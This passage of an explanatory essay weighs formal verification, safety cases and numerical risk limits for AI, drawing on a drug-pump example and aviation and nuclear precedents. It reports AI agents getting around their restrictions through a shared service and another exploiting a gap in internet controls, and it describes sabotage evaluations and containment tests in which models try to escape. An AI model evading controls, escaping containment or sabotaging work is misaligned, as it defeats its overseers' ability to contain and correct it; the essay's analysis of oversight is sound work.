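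- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the pump, suppose that half of the drug in a patient's body remains after an hour. If *x* is the amount now and *d* is the next dose, the amount after that dose is 0.5*x* + *d*.
- **A safety specification** states which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the amount in the body must never exceed 10 milligrams.
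- **A verifier** checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. Suppose the pump refuses any dose above 5 milligrams. A patient starts with none of the drug. If the amount is at most 10 at any hour, then an hour later it is at most 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. It can therefore never exceed 10, however long the treatment lasts and whatever dose the AI asks for.

The proof is stronger than a test result because it covers every possible sequence of doses, but it applies only to the equation. In a patient with weak kidneys, 80% of the drug might remain after an hour. Three hourly doses of 5 milligrams would then take the amount to 5, 9 and 12.2 milligrams, which is above the limit even though the proof contains no error.

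Critics say that nobody can adequately model the world outside such simple cases. In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong proofs about the physical world would need far more detailed models and measurements than anyone is likely to have. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports him. Its agents got around their restrictions through a shared software service, and in September another agent found a gap in the company's internet controls and questioned a public chatbot. A proof that covered only the known connections would have missed any other route.

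Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be incomplete. It can cautiously allow for a range of possibilities, and the system can switch to a safe mode when events contradict the model's predictions. The hospital could assume that up to 80% of the drug might remain, and lower the largest dose to 2 milligrams. Since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, the guarantee would then cover patients with weak kidneys too. But a patient with healthy kidneys could never have more than 4 milligrams in the body, which might leave them in pain. A cautious model of a whole economy would probably rule out nearly everything useful.

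Harms are also hard to specify. The pump's specification does not mention allergic reactions or other drugs, and a pump that delivered nothing would satisfy it. The programme's proponents reply that a specification need only exclude the worst outcomes, not capture everything people value, and that researchers can start with narrow tasks. This is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers can define a safe voltage, but less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same chemistry answer may help one user study and another poison someone.

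Stanovsky and colleagues object that the largest models are too complex to verify. They say that even proving that a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, a class of problem for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Engineers often solve particular problems of this type, such as checking chip designs, but frontier models have billions of adjustable numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by verifying the AI's output rather than the AI itself. The proof about the pump, for example, did not depend on how the AI chooses its doses.

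Proofs also take much less work to write than they once did. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. In September 2025 a team that included Tegmark published a test in which language models were given formal specifications and had to write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. This progress makes it more realistic to verify the software around a model, such as its sandbox. It does not help with the rest of the problem, because the researchers supplied the specifications and the programs did not have to deal with patients or attackers.

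### What developers have produced

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It said a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, but it published only sketches of arguments and thought a full case could run to hundreds of pages. In 2025 the company released a trial report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk very low but not completely negligible. A regulator could not tell from those words whether it meant 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

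OpenAI took up safety cases after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This requirement would apply earlier than most proposals for approval, at the stage when the July attack began to develop. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because complications from new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover a model's later use inside the company or by customers.

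Several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, could each veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to a serious alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. That rule might have helped in June, when staff investigated an alarm and let the test continue, but only if they had also judged the alarm correctly. Developers would also keep records that agents cannot alter and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop.

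In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that fully adopting these guidelines would put the industry far ahead of its current practice but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of known risks, and wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also give a risk model more data, since attempts are more common than successes.

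By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to staff use to public use. It tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The results could support one claim in a safety case, though a failed escape by today's models is weak evidence that the next ones would also fail. OpenAI's own managers and board committee still decide whether a safety case is good enough.

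### Who should set the limit

Experts can estimate a risk, but deciding how much of it other people should have to accept is a political choice. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits, though their numbers measure different things.

| Field | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US and European airliners | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each system failure that could destroy the aircraft |
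| US nuclear reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Serious damage to the reactor's core |
| US nuclear reactors | About 1 in 2 million per year | An average neighbour's risk of dying soon after an accident |

Aviation officials derived their figure from experience. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of them. The officials wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident, so each could occur only once in a billion hours. The Federal Aviation Administration also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy the aircraft, which gives some protection against errors in the arithmetic.

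The number is useful only if the company correctly classifies possible failures by severity. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond properly if the 737 MAX's new flight-control software activated by mistake, so it rated that failure below "catastrophic" and the strictest limit did not apply. The software contributed to the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986 after public consultation. One goal is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death, which gives the figure of about 1 in 2 million. The limit for core damage is a guideline that supports this goal. Tegmark told Ball that the law requires a company to show a meltdown risk of less than one in 10,000 years before it can start building, but this overstates the guideline's legal force. Severe core accidents have also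 been more frequent than the guideline's limit. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima make five in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one in 4,000, although most of those years involved older designs.

An AI law could not just copy one of these numbers. Core damage at Three Mile Island is not known to have killed anyone, whereas a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that AI would kill everyone on Earth would amount to about 800,000 expected deaths a year, not counting the loss of all future generations. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. If a law allowed each new model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers released ten models a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 9.5%, assuming the risks were independent. A limit on the whole industry's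 yearly risk would avoid this, but officials would then have to divide it among competing companies.

On 1 December 2026 OpenAI said society should decide how far AI may exceed human abilities. It proposed common limits on capability, which could rise as safety methods improve, and said a company should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It favours measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also measures ability, not danger, so society would still need a way to decide how much risk each limit allowed.

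Companies also have a reason to produce estimates that fall just under any limit. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the programme ended with two losses in 135 flights.
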